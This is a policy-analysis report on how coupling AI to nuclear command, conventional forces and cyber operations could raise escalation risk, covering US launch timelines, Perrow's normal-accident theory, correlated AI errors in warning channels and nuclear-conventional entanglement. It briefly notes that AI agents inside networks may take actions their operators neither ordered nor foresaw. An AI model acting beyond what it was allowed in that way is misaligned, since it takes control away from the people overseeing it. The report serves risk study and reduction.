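# AI Coupled with Nuclear and Cyber Weapons: Escalation, Destructive Potential and Uncertainty

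## How wars escalate and how nuclear orders are given

Nuclear escalation is the process by which a crisis or a non-nuclear war grows until a state uses nuclear weapons. Strategists have studied it since the early Cold War, mostly with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. Armed forces are now connecting artificial intelligence (AI) to conventional weapons, cyber operations, intelligence work and parts of the systems that warn of nuclear attack. Some analysts fear that a failure or an attack could spread through these links from one kind of warfare to another and eventually reach nuclear forces. Others answer that people still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and that better information could make a mistaken decision less likely. Both positions depend on how wars escalate and how a nuclear order gets from a leader to a missile crew.

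### The domains

A domain is an area of military action. The nuclear domain includes warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the systems used to command them. The conventional domain covers armed force without nuclear weapons, from artillery to drones and cruise missiles. In the cyber domain, states break into computers and networks to spy, alter data or disable machines. Space is also a domain, because satellites relay orders and detect missile launches.

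Several features of cyber operations can affect escalation. Attackers usually work in secret because a victim that learns of a flaw will repair it. This makes it hard for a state to frighten an opponent by displaying a cyber capability, as it could by displaying a missile. The effects are often reversible because the victim can restore its data and restart its machines. Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, was an exception, as it physically damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Cyber operations are also hard for outsiders to observe. Satellites cannot photograph an intrusion, and an attacker may use the same access to a network first for spying and later for sabotage.

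It is unclear whether these features of cyber operations make escalation more or less likely. A reversible, deniable act leaves the victim room not to respond, unlike the bombing of an airfield. But in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Wan (2026) points out that states have no settled view of which cyber acts amount to a "use of force" or an "armed attack" in international law, and that small incidents which nobody treats as force individually may be viewed differently together. An attacker may therefore cross the victim's threshold without intending to.

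### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. American NC3 includes perhaps 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It is the best documented of any country's. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists study, reconstructs it from official papers and from interviews with people including a former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

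If an opponent fires land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and send it to Strategic Command, the Pentagon's command centre and NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning organisation. Within minutes, duty teams tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. Ground radars can confirm the missiles in mid-flight about ten minutes after launch, depending on where they were launched. The radars work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so a single fault is unlikely to affect both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) calls this cross-check "dual phenomenology".

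Meanwhile, officers open an emergency conference and bring in increasingly senior people. If a mass attack appeared to be under way without warning, they would probably call the president immediately, so the president could be deciding before the radars have reported. An aide who is always nearby carries a case with a book of prepared strike options. The president may choose one, ask planners for a new one (there is time for this only if the strike is small), or wait. To give an order, the president reads out a code that proves his or her identity. The Pentagon command centre then turns the order into an encrypted message of roughly 150 characters and can send it in about one minute.

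Launch crews check the codes in the launch order against codes in their own safes. ICBMs can leave their silos about two minutes after the crews receive the order. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five two-person crews, and the votes of two crews are enough to fire. Missiles on submarines are ready for launch about 15 minutes after the order. Nobody can recall or disarm either kind of missile in flight.

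The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* puts a missile's flight time to US territory at 30 minutes, or 15 from a submarine that has moved forward. Sending the order and firing the ICBMs takes three minutes, so launching them before a 30-minute attack lands leaves 27 minutes for detection, assessment, conference and decision. An attack from a submarine close to the coast leaves 12. Allowing for the mechanical steps, some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service put the president's own share of the time at less than ten minutes.

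Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, given the locks, codes and two-person rules. She worries more about the warning systems. A former Pentagon official told her that confidence in a warning can be very high but is almost never absolute, and American systems have raised false alarms before. The locks and codes would not stop a president who gave a valid order based on a false warning.

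Other nuclear states organise command and control differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, describe China's system as simpler and free of Cold War hardware, while India and Pakistan place authority in councils under their prime ministers and keep their command centres close to the seat of government. This gives tighter control with less equipment but may create a single point of failure. Most of the American systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap known as entanglement.

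### Three ways to escalate

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as crossing a significant threshold. Thresholds are subjective, and the two sides may not share them. In 1995, for example, NATO planners chose cruise missiles for a strike in Bosnia because they suited the target, but Serb leaders saw the first use of such missiles as a major escalation.

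In *deliberate* escalation, a government knows it is crossing a line and expects to gain. Germany did this in 1917, when it tried to starve Britain of supplies by letting its submarines sink merchant ships without restriction. The gamble failed and helped bring the United States into the war.

*Inadvertent* escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the act to be escalatory. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command pushed north through Korea. American leaders had considered the possibility that China would intervene but dismissed it. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army, and the war continued for more than two years.

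*Accidental* escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities systematically.

Different causes of escalation require different remedies. Threats of retaliation may deter a government that is considering a deliberate step, but they will not deter one that does not realize the step is escalatory. In that case, its opponent has to explain what it will not tolerate, and may be reluctant to do so because the explanation reveals where it is weak. Armed forces rely on training, strict rules and reliable equipment to prevent accidents.

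A commentary by CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a good reason to doubt accounts in which a single accident forces governments into war. It is a weaker argument against inadvertent escalation within a war. In Korea, policymakers on both sides authorised every important move and still ended up in a war that Washington had not expected.

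### Why anyone would strike first

Nuclear war would be ruinous for both sides, so a leader needs a strong reason to start one. The most dangerous reason is the belief that the other side is about to attack. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. It depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked.

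Leaders who fear an attack have more reason to strike first if doing so would destroy most of the opponent's weapons. Let *H* be the harm their state would suffer if the opponent struck first, *h* the harm from the opponent's retaliation if their state struck first, and *p* the probability, in their judgment, that the opponent is about to attack. The expected harm is *p* × *H* from waiting and *h* from striking first, so striking first reduces the expected harm only if *p* is greater than *h*/*H*. When the opponent has a secure second strike, *h* is nearly as large as *H*. If it is 90 per cent as large, leaders would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an imminent attack for a first strike to reduce the expected harm. If a first strike could destroy most of the opponent's weapons, so that *h* fell to a tenth of *H*, they would have to be only a little over 10 per cent sure.

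The model is crude because it leaves out conscience, politics and the possibility that a crisis will pass. But it separates two sources of danger. A false or ambiguous warning raises *p*, and a better ability to find and destroy an opponent's nuclear forces (counterforce capability) lowers *h*.

A state's own second-strike capability relieves the pressure to launch quickly, since leaders who know that their weapons will survive can wait. Defenders of the American system, whose case appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, say that US forces can withstand a first attack and that no rule obliges a president to launch on a warning. Submarines hidden at sea can withstand such an attack, but the Arms Control Association piece describes the silo-based missiles, the bombers in their normal peacetime posture and the command system itself as acutely vulnerable. The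 command system's vulnerability is a problem even for the submarines, because a surviving submarine still needs an order to launch.

### Ladder and wormhole

The standard picture of how a conflict escalates to nuclear war comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn. His book *On Escalation* (1965) describes a ladder of 44 rungs, from a low-level crisis to all-out nuclear war. More than half of the rungs involve some use of nuclear weapons. Kahn argued that even nuclear war has degrees, and that the two sides can bargain and stop at any of them. The ladder is more a tool for thinking than a law, but it implies that nuclear use should come late, after visible steps and probably after serious conventional fighting, and that governments should have chances along the way to signal, pause or climb down.

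In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age*, Hersman (2020) argues that Kahn's escalation ladder no longer describes the dangers well. The ladder assumes that both sides roughly agree on what counts as a proportionate reply and on the order of the rungs. Hersman instead compares escalation to a wormhole, which opens suddenly and takes the parties from low-level hostility to a strategic crisis without the steps between.

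Hersman's argument starts from the stability-instability paradox, which Glenn Snyder proposed in 1965. If each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack makes all-out nuclear war unthinkable, both may feel freer to fight small wars. During the Cold War, certain habits limited these wars. The superpowers fought through proxies where they could, stayed off each other's home territory and, after the Cuban missile crisis, took care to communicate. Hersman claims that digital tactics break these habits. Disinformation, forged video and cyber attacks work inside the opponent's own society, through proxies whom nobody fully controls, and can discredit a government just when it must manage a crisis. A second wormhole could open where conventional and nuclear forces share satellites and radars, and a third among regional nuclear powers with smaller arsenals and little territory to fall back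 on. She concludes that the risk of a strategic crisis may rise even while the risk of conventional war between nuclear states falls.

There is little evidence of actual jumps. Hersman's most detailed example is the crisis of February 2019, when a suicide bombing killed 40 Indian paramilitaries in Kashmir. False stories spread through WhatsApp and Facebook, and the two governments never even agreed on whether India had shot down a Pakistani fighter. Yet the military events followed a familiar order (a terrorist attack, an Indian air strike, a Pakistani reply, an air battle) and then stopped. An article from CSIS, another Washington think tank, finds Kahn's ladder still useful but too linear for India and Pakistan, which seems about right.

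Hersman's picture faced a harder test in June 2025, when Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, sent 117 small drones against Russian airfields in an operation it called Spider Web. Wan reports estimates that 10 to 13 of the bombers put out of action could carry nuclear weapons. Attacking an opponent's strategic bombers ranks high on any escalation ladder, and Ukraine did it with drones that reportedly cost at most a few thousand dollars each. That much fits Hersman's picture, but the rest of the jump, to a nuclear response, did not follow. Some Russian military bloggers demanded one, but Russian officials did not take up the call. No one has yet seen a complete wormhole, but this is only mildly reassuring because there have been so few crises between nuclear-armed states.

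### The kinds of AI

"AI" here covers several technologies that fail in different ways. The oldest related technology in nuclear systems is rule-based software, which has long helped warning systems identify missile launches. Mishra and Reiner (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that nuclear planners have preferred such programs because the same input always gives the same output and engineers can check the logic.

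*Image and signal recognition* mostly uses deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Such a system can pick out a vehicle in a satellite photograph or a submarine's sound in ocean noise. It can misidentify things unlike its examples, and may need retraining when its surroundings change.

*Autonomous vehicles* (drones in the air, on land or at sea) combine automated recognition with steering and sometimes a weapon. Their mistakes happen in the physical world, where an opponent can see them and may think they were deliberate policy. Wan describes the Spider Web drones as trained with AI.

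*Language models*, the technology behind chatbots, are trained on enormous amounts of text and produce text in response. A military staff could use one for decision support, which means sorting or interpreting information, or proposing options to a human who decides. The typical fault in this use is an answer that reads well but is wrong.

*AI agents* use software tools on their own to carry out tasks with many steps. They are a particular concern in cyber operations because an agent inside a network can do things its operator neither ordered nor foresaw.

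It is uncertain how much of this has entered NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory can test a language model without putting it into the chain of command. Two months later, Mishra and Reiner, two of the same three authors, wrote that the AI going into NC3 was still narrow, meaning it was used for specific tasks such as monitoring, detection and predicting equipment failures. US Strategic Command wants AI to speed up human decisions and promises to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision on nuclear use.

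## What coupling means and how it raises risk

Coupling is a link through which an event in one system changes what happens in another. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a cyber operation disrupted a satellite network run by the company Viasat and cut internet access across Ukraine. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Moscow for the operation. Wan (2026), in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, uses the case to show how one operation can affect several domains.

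Most coupling is deliberate. Satellites, ground stations and command posts can warn a president only because each passes on what it receives. The danger of a link depends partly on how tight it is. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, defines a tightly coupled system as one in which "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes slack as time, visibility and the opportunity for a person to step in. A government can therefore loosen a link without changing any equipment, for example by deciding not to launch missiles on a warning alone.

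### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. He recounts in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, that four things failed there. Operators could easily have handled any one of them, and three had happened before, but the four interacted in a way nobody had foreseen. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted.

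He concluded that *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling* make a system prone to such accidents. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot quickly understand. Signs of this complexity include feedback loops, components that serve several functions at once, and instruments that measure a condition only indirectly. In a tightly coupled system, steps cannot wait or change order, there is only one way to do the job, and the only spares are those provided in advance.

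A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called this a "normal accident" because the possibility is built into the system, though he expected such accidents to be rare. Preventable failures of a single component are far more common. He counted nuclear weapons and military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems.

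These systems also need central control over fast processes, because only people at the top of the organisation see the whole system, but they need people on the spot who are free to improvise when parts interact unexpectedly. This conflict is acute in nuclear command, since no government wants a missile crew to improvise a launch, but it may need a junior officer to doubt an alarm.

AI could make a system both more complex and more tightly coupled. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide that applies Perrow's theory to AI, argues that adding AI components and giving them broader roles makes a system harder to understand, and so more prone to normal accidents. Horowitz and his co-authors add that automation can tighten coupling and speed up events until people have no chance to intervene. Neither effect is inevitable. A program that explains confusing instrument readings,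 like those the operators faced at Three Mile Island, would make a system easier to understand.

### The case for well-run organisations

A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisations can run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids. They found organisations that put safety first, trained constantly, learned from mistakes and let front-line staff act on what they saw. These organisations also relied on redundancy, meaning backups that take over or raise an alarm when the main part fails. The researchers thought that a well-designed organisation could make up for its members' weaknesses, including their imperfect rationality.

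The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow because their safety record seemed excellent. Sagan found records in formerly classified archives of nuclear-armed bombers that had got lost and flown into the Soviet warning net, and of Air Force officers who had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. He summarised the causes in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995). Added safety devices often created hidden common-mode failures, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate parts. Tight coupling let failures spread quickly. Military organisations' own interests also limited what they learned from near-accidents.

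One of his main cases, the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, shows how a backup can create a new danger. The United States had an early-warning radar at Thule and kept a bomber nearby so that its crew could report whether a sudden loss of contact with the radar meant an attack or a broken link. The bomber, which carried hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one close to the base could have destroyed the radar and the aircraft together, and losing contact with both at once would have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

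Sagan concluded that the armed forces had done worse than the public knew but better than anyone should have expected. He also thought those who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely forever should have to prove it.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that Sagan's near misses could show either how lucky the United States was or how well its defences worked. It also notes that several industries in Perrow's most dangerous category have good safety records. Commercial aircraft rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, while mining, which he classed as fairly simple, has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

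High reliability theory has an equally serious problem. Leveson and colleagues argue that the organisations it studied were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that controllers have time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson add that war brings goals that compete with safety, and they cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. Peacetime reliability is therefore weak evidence of how nuclear command would perform in a war, and no organisation has real experience of that.

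The absence of a catastrophe does little to show whether high reliability theory or Perrow is right. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 45 per cent chance of eighty years without one. Details of the near misses are more informative. A near miss favours high reliability theory if a safeguard stopped the kind of failure it was built to stop, and Perrow if it ended well by luck or because someone distrusted the system. Borrie reports that a 2014 Chatham House study found many cases of the second kind, in which only one person's judgment prevented nuclear use. But a study of close calls will tend to miss faults that safeguards stopped early, so the share of all faults that are stopped this way remains unknown.

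A fairer test would measure coupling from a system's design before anyone looked at its accidents, and then compare systems with similar hazards. It would also check whether the same fault came back after an organisation had reported it, and whether adding backups lowered the accident rate. Perrow cites one study of this type, on chemical plants, that supports him. He also acknowledges that the change of date in the year 2000 did not turn out as his theory suggested. There were many computer failures around the world, but they stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than he and others had thought.

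Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is probably too strong, because engineers can often simplify a system or separate its parts instead of adding backups. His two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, are still a good guide to where accidents are likely to start. Armed forces also choose to couple their systems, usually to gain speed or efficiency.

### Four links that AI can create or strengthen

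*Shared data* is the simplest link. If conventional and nuclear staffs use the same satellite images or the same computer-generated picture of a battle, a false entry reaches both. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, warn that AI errors could spread undetected through complex command systems even if people remain in charge. A program that merges many sources into one picture makes this worse if it hides where each item came from, because an officer may then think two reports from the same source confirm each other.

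Two systems with *shared software or models* can fail together even if no data pass between them. Horowitz and his co-authors recount that in 2007 eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line and a software fault disabled their navigation, their fuel systems and some of their communications. All eight ran the same software and met the same condition, so the fault did not have to spread from one aircraft to another. If several commands bought the same AI model, it could fail in all of them at once.

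An *automatic trigger* starts an action in one system when another produces a certain output. For example, a network defence program might cut off part of a military network when it detects an intruder, taking offline a radar that uses that part. How tight this link is depends on whether a person must approve the action and has time to refuse. If both sides in a conflict use automatic triggers, each side's action may set off the other's.

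The fourth link is *an opponent's inference* from one domain to another, which requires no technical connection between them. Wan thinks Ukraine's Spider Web attack could have been far more escalatory if Russia had concluded that Western governments were using Ukraine to weaken its nuclear forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described several ways that attacks in a conventional war could lead to such conclusions. AI adds further uncertainty because an opponent may not know whether a commander ordered an action by a drone or cyber agent.

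Engineers can remove the first three links by separating data, using different software or requiring a person's approval. The fourth is outside their control because an opponent may not believe that a state's nuclear and conventional systems are separate, even when they are entirely separate.

### Two warning channels

An example with hypothetical numbers shows the effect of a shared cause. Suppose a state has two warning channels, such as satellites and radars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false alarm on any given day. If the channels are independent, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is about once every 2,700 years.

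Now suppose the state installs one AI model to process both feeds, and a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from faults in that model, which affect both channels at once. The chance of a shared failure is 1/10 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Independent failures that coincide add less than one in a million, so the total is still about 1 in 10,000, or once in 27 years. The two channels now fail together about a hundred times as often as before, even though each is as reliable as it was.

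Improving the channels does not necessarily solve the problem. If the model made each channel ten times more reliable but a tenth of the remaining false alarms had a shared cause, the two would fail together about once in 100,000 days, ten times as often as the original channels, which were less reliable but independent. Testing each channel separately would show the improvement but not the increase in joint failures.

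Nobody has published a figure for military warning systems that would show whether a shared tenth is realistic, but there is some evidence from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying from two suppliers may therefore provide less independence than a military buyer expects.

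In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors (1 would mean that the errors rose and fell together perfectly). This figure somewhat overstates the problem because Spiro calculated all the models' errors on a question from the same outcome, so even two forecasters who always answered "about 50 per cent" would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The models are also no longer current. Neither study shows how often an infrared satellite and a radar would fail together, but both suggest that AI systems built by different companies are not necessarily independent.

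AI can also reduce the danger. Suppose the state keeps the two channels with the shared fault and adds an AI check that uses a third kind of sensor, was developed separately and never sees the other two channels' outputs. If its errors are independent of theirs and it wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 100, the chance that all three are wrong falls to 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. Even this mediocre check is enough to offset the risk added by the shared fault.

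But if all three channels must agree before officers treat an alarm as real, and the new check misses 1 real attack in 100, the state will sometimes get no warning of an attack. A government that fears this may accept an alarm from any one channel, but then every added channel brings more false alarms. Borrie quotes Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, on the same conflict in the Cold War, when measures to speed up the intended use of nuclear weapons competed with measures to prevent unintended use.

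Saltini and Pan want governments to do such calculations in practice. They propose a limit on the risk of accidental launch, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year, and an "event tree" to check it. The tree starts with an error, such as an AI system generating false threat data, and traces it through each safeguard. A backup system may correct the error, and if it doesn't, an operator may check the source. The risk is the probability that every safeguard fails. Analysts must estimate the chance that the operator fails given that the backup has already failed. An operator who sees a false report on two screens is more likely to believe it, so multiplying the backup's failure rate by the operator's usual failure rate would make the system look much safer than it is. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational factors poorly, and that states may find the risk impossible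 to quantify with confidence.

### Three meanings of destructive potential

Claims that AI makes nuclear weapons "more destructive" can mean different things. In the narrowest sense, destructive potential is explosive yield, the energy a warhead releases. Connecting AI to a warhead's command system does not change the warhead's yield.

Destructive potential can also mean the force a state can use effectively. A warhead adds little to that force if its missile cannot survive an attack, reach its target or receive an order. AI could increase usable force by finding targets or guiding cheap drones, and could reduce it by helping the other side intercept missiles or locate launchers.

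The broadest meaning is *expected destruction*, the probability of an event multiplied by its size. If a war that would kill 100 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, the expected toll is 100,000 deaths a year. If the chance doubles, so does the expected toll, even if the number of warheads stays the same. Most arguments about AI and nuclear escalation are about expected destruction, especially the probability.

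The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) divides risk further, into threat × vulnerability × consequence, and argues that AI may affect all three at once. Because the terms are multiplied, the risk would nearly double if each rose by a quarter. The formula is useful for sorting arguments, but nobody can measure the terms precisely. Measuring risk by expected destruction also means treating a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain smaller one, which many people would reject if the enormous loss were the end of a civilisation.

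### Three kinds of uncertainty

Leaders in a crisis may be unsure about the facts, such as whether missiles are in the air or what has damaged a satellite. AI can help most with this kind of uncertainty because it can search more images and signals than any human staff could.

They may also be unsure about the opponent's *intent*, and better sensors help much less with this. After Spider Web, Russian commanders could not have learned what Western governments had intended by counting the damaged bombers. A program might estimate intent from past behaviour, but it would have very few nuclear crises to learn from, and an opponent may be hiding its intentions or not have settled on any.

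Finally, leaders may be unsure about *their own systems*. They may not know whether an intruder has altered their data, whether a warning program is working, or whether an order will get through. Saltini and Pan note that people often cannot tell how an AI model reached its conclusion, and that the systems that inform nuclear decisions are already complex and opaque. AI could therefore give leaders more facts but less reason to trust them.

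Suppose that, before either of the two channels sounds an alarm, leaders put the chance of an attack today at one in a million, and that a real attack would certainly set off both. Both now sound. If the leaders believe the channels are independent, they should think a false double alarm as likely as an attack, and so be 50 per cent sure that the attack is real. If they know about the shared fault, they should be only about 1 per cent sure. The threshold for a disarming first strike is about 10 per cent, so not knowing about the fault could change their decision. In a severe crisis, knowing about it might not keep them below that threshold. If they already put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 1,000, the double alarm should leave them about 91 per cent sure, even after allowing for the fault.

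## Entanglement of nuclear and conventional forces

In a war, an opponent may deliberately damage a nuclear warning system for reasons that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear attack also help to intercept conventional missiles. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, which could help Russia to attack satellites. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) uses the term entanglement for such shared systems, and also for aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional units that share a base, and nuclear systems that have no conventional role but that conventional or cyber weapons could damage.

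### From Norway to Taiwan

The theory began with the Cold War in Europe. In *Inadvertent Nuclear War?*, Posen (1982) warned that a large conventional war could push leaders into decisions they had never meant to take. He focused on NATO's northern flank, near the Arctic waters where the Soviet Union kept many of its nuclear missile submarines. NATO navies hunting Soviet attack submarines there might also sink missile submarines, and Moscow would lose part of its nuclear force before anyone had fired a nuclear weapon. In *Inadvertent Escalation*, Posen (1991) added the air and ground wars in central Europe. He argued that ordinary military operations would create the pressure to escalate, even if there were no accident and no government preferred nuclear war.

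In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. She concluded that China might see limited nuclear use as its "least-bad response" to American attacks that threatened its ability to retaliate. She calls such attacks *conventional counterforce*, meaning conventional attacks that destroy or endanger part of a nuclear arsenal, whether or not the attacker intends this.

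*The U.S.-China Nuclear Relationship* (Talmadge, 2021), testimony to a congressional commission, describes how a conventional campaign could threaten China's nuclear forces. China's DF-21 missile has nuclear and conventional versions. Their launch brigades operate in different places but belong to the same bases, and may share roads, depots and communications. Crews of the newer DF-26 can reportedly swap nuclear and conventional warheads, so an attack on any DF-26 launcher would be an attack on a nuclear-capable one. China also uses the same shore-based radio transmitters to reach its attack submarines and its nuclear-armed submarines. American commanders would want to disable the transmitters to win the naval battle, but this would also cut Beijing off from its nuclear-armed submarines. Destroying air defences near the fighting would open corridors through which American aircraft could reach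 nuclear bases.

No single loss would be decisive, since China keeps several brigades of intercontinental missiles in its far west. Talmadge worries more about the overall pattern of losses. Chinese leaders, with damaged communications and poor information, might conclude that Washington was targeting the whole arsenal. They could then use nuclear weapons against the air bases that most threatened it, or detonate one at sea as a warning. She acknowledges that this is her own deduction and that Chinese experts often say China would not bargain with nuclear weapons in this way.

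Talmadge's historical evidence is China's 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union. Chinese leaders at first dismissed Soviet nuclear threats, then became convinced on three occasions that an attack was imminent. They put their small nuclear force on alert and appear to have considered using it, although Moscow never intended to carry out its threats. In *Article Review 85*, a review of Talmadge's original article, Leveringhaus (2017) is cautious about this case because historians have not fully explored the archives and China was only just emerging from the fiercest phase of the Cultural Revolution. Leveringhaus also objects that Talmadge treats the beliefs of China's leaders as decisive but takes her evidence of those beliefs from scholars and former officers.

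*Dangerous Confidence?* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2019) reports that Chinese strategists were confident a war with the United States would stay non-nuclear, and that China planned to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation. This makes a deliberate Chinese first strike less likely, but the same confidence could keep Chinese leaders from noticing that a war was becoming more dangerous.

### Radars, satellites and Acton's three mechanisms

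Posen and Talmadge mostly consider forces near the fighting. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) looks instead at satellites, radars and transmitters that are in orbit or far from the battlefield. Acton is concerned with "incidental attacks", in which one side strikes a dual-use system to gain a conventional advantage and also damages the other's nuclear command. A summary of the article, *Inadvertent Escalation and the Entanglement of Nuclear Command-and Control Capabilities* (Acton, 2018), gives several reasons to expect more such attacks. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons are improving, the American command system has fewer backups than it once had, and all three powers appear to be planning attacks on their opponents' command systems. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) also expect threats to dual-use command systems to be the main source of miscalculation.

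Acton describes three ways in which an incidental attack could lead to escalation.

Posen and Talmadge had *crisis instability* in mind, a mechanism that begins with a state that already doubts its nuclear forces would survive a war. China and Russia both fear that American precision weapons could destroy most of their missiles and that American defences could intercept the rest. Suppose that, during a conventional war, the United States destroys an early-warning radar that Russia's nuclear forces depend on, in order to protect its own satellites. Moscow cannot be sure of the motive. Fearing that an attack on its nuclear forces will follow, it disperses its mobile missiles, puts bombers on alert or threatens to use nuclear weapons. Washington may mistake these steps for preparations to strike first. If the United States had attacked Russia's warning satellites instead, Acton and colleagues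 think Moscow might begin the launch sequence for its ICBMs so that it could fire them at very short notice.

In *misinterpreted warning*, the attack falls on the United States, whose leaders have little reason to fear losing their deterrent. Suppose Russia is firing conventional missiles at targets in Europe and American defences are stopping them. Russia then has a conventional reason to attack the satellites and radars that guide those defences. But they also guide the defences of the American homeland, so Russia would also have reason to attack them if it were about to launch a limited nuclear strike there. Washington cannot tell from the damage which purpose Russia had, and may wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is coming.

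Few early-warning radars currently have both nuclear and conventional roles. According to *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), the radar at Fylingdales in northern England is the only large American one likely to matter much against conventional missiles, but longer-range conventional missiles would give others the same dual role. Satellites are a wider problem. According to a Russian study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2017), interference with their radio links could disable them or create a false warning of attack.

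Losing the satellites and having only the radars to rely on would also cut the time available to a president in a 30-minute attack from 27 minutes to about 17.

The more readily an opponent would attack the satellites for conventional reasons, the less their loss should alarm Washington. Suppose American leaders put the chance of an imminent nuclear strike at 1 in 100, and think an opponent planning one would attack the satellites first 9 times in 10. If they believe an opponent with no such plan would attack them only 1 time in 100, losing the satellites should raise their estimate of a nuclear strike to about 48 per cent. If they know that such an opponent would do it 3 times in 10, the estimate should rise only to about 3 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Acton thinks that simply making leaders aware of the conventional motive would reduce the danger.

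The *damage-limitation window* is the period in which a state can still limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. The United States openly plans to do this by destroying as many enemy weapons as possible and intercepting the rest. This would require sensors that can find mobile missiles and guide interceptors, and many of these also serve conventional forces. If China began to destroy them in a conventional war, Washington might fear that it would be unable to limit the damage by the time the war turned nuclear. It would then be under pressure to act while it still could, even if no one believed that a nuclear attack was imminent.

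This is probably the weakest of the three mechanisms. Acton himself says that American damage-limitation operations would almost certainly fail against China or Russia, so the mechanism depends on leaders escalating to preserve an option that is so unlikely to work. He replies that political leaders may not know this, which is plausible but hard to test.

In all of these cases, Acton considers immediate nuclear use less likely than nuclear threats, the dispersal of missiles, or conventional strikes deep inside the opponent's territory, for example on anti-satellite weapons. Each of these three responses could lead to further escalation.

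### The case against

*Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?* (Kroenig and Massa, 2021), a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, rejects most of this. It criticizes writers on entanglement for rarely explaining why a leader would decide to launch. Their usual explanation, stated or implied, is "use it or lose it", meaning that a state that expects to lose its nuclear weapons would rather fire them.

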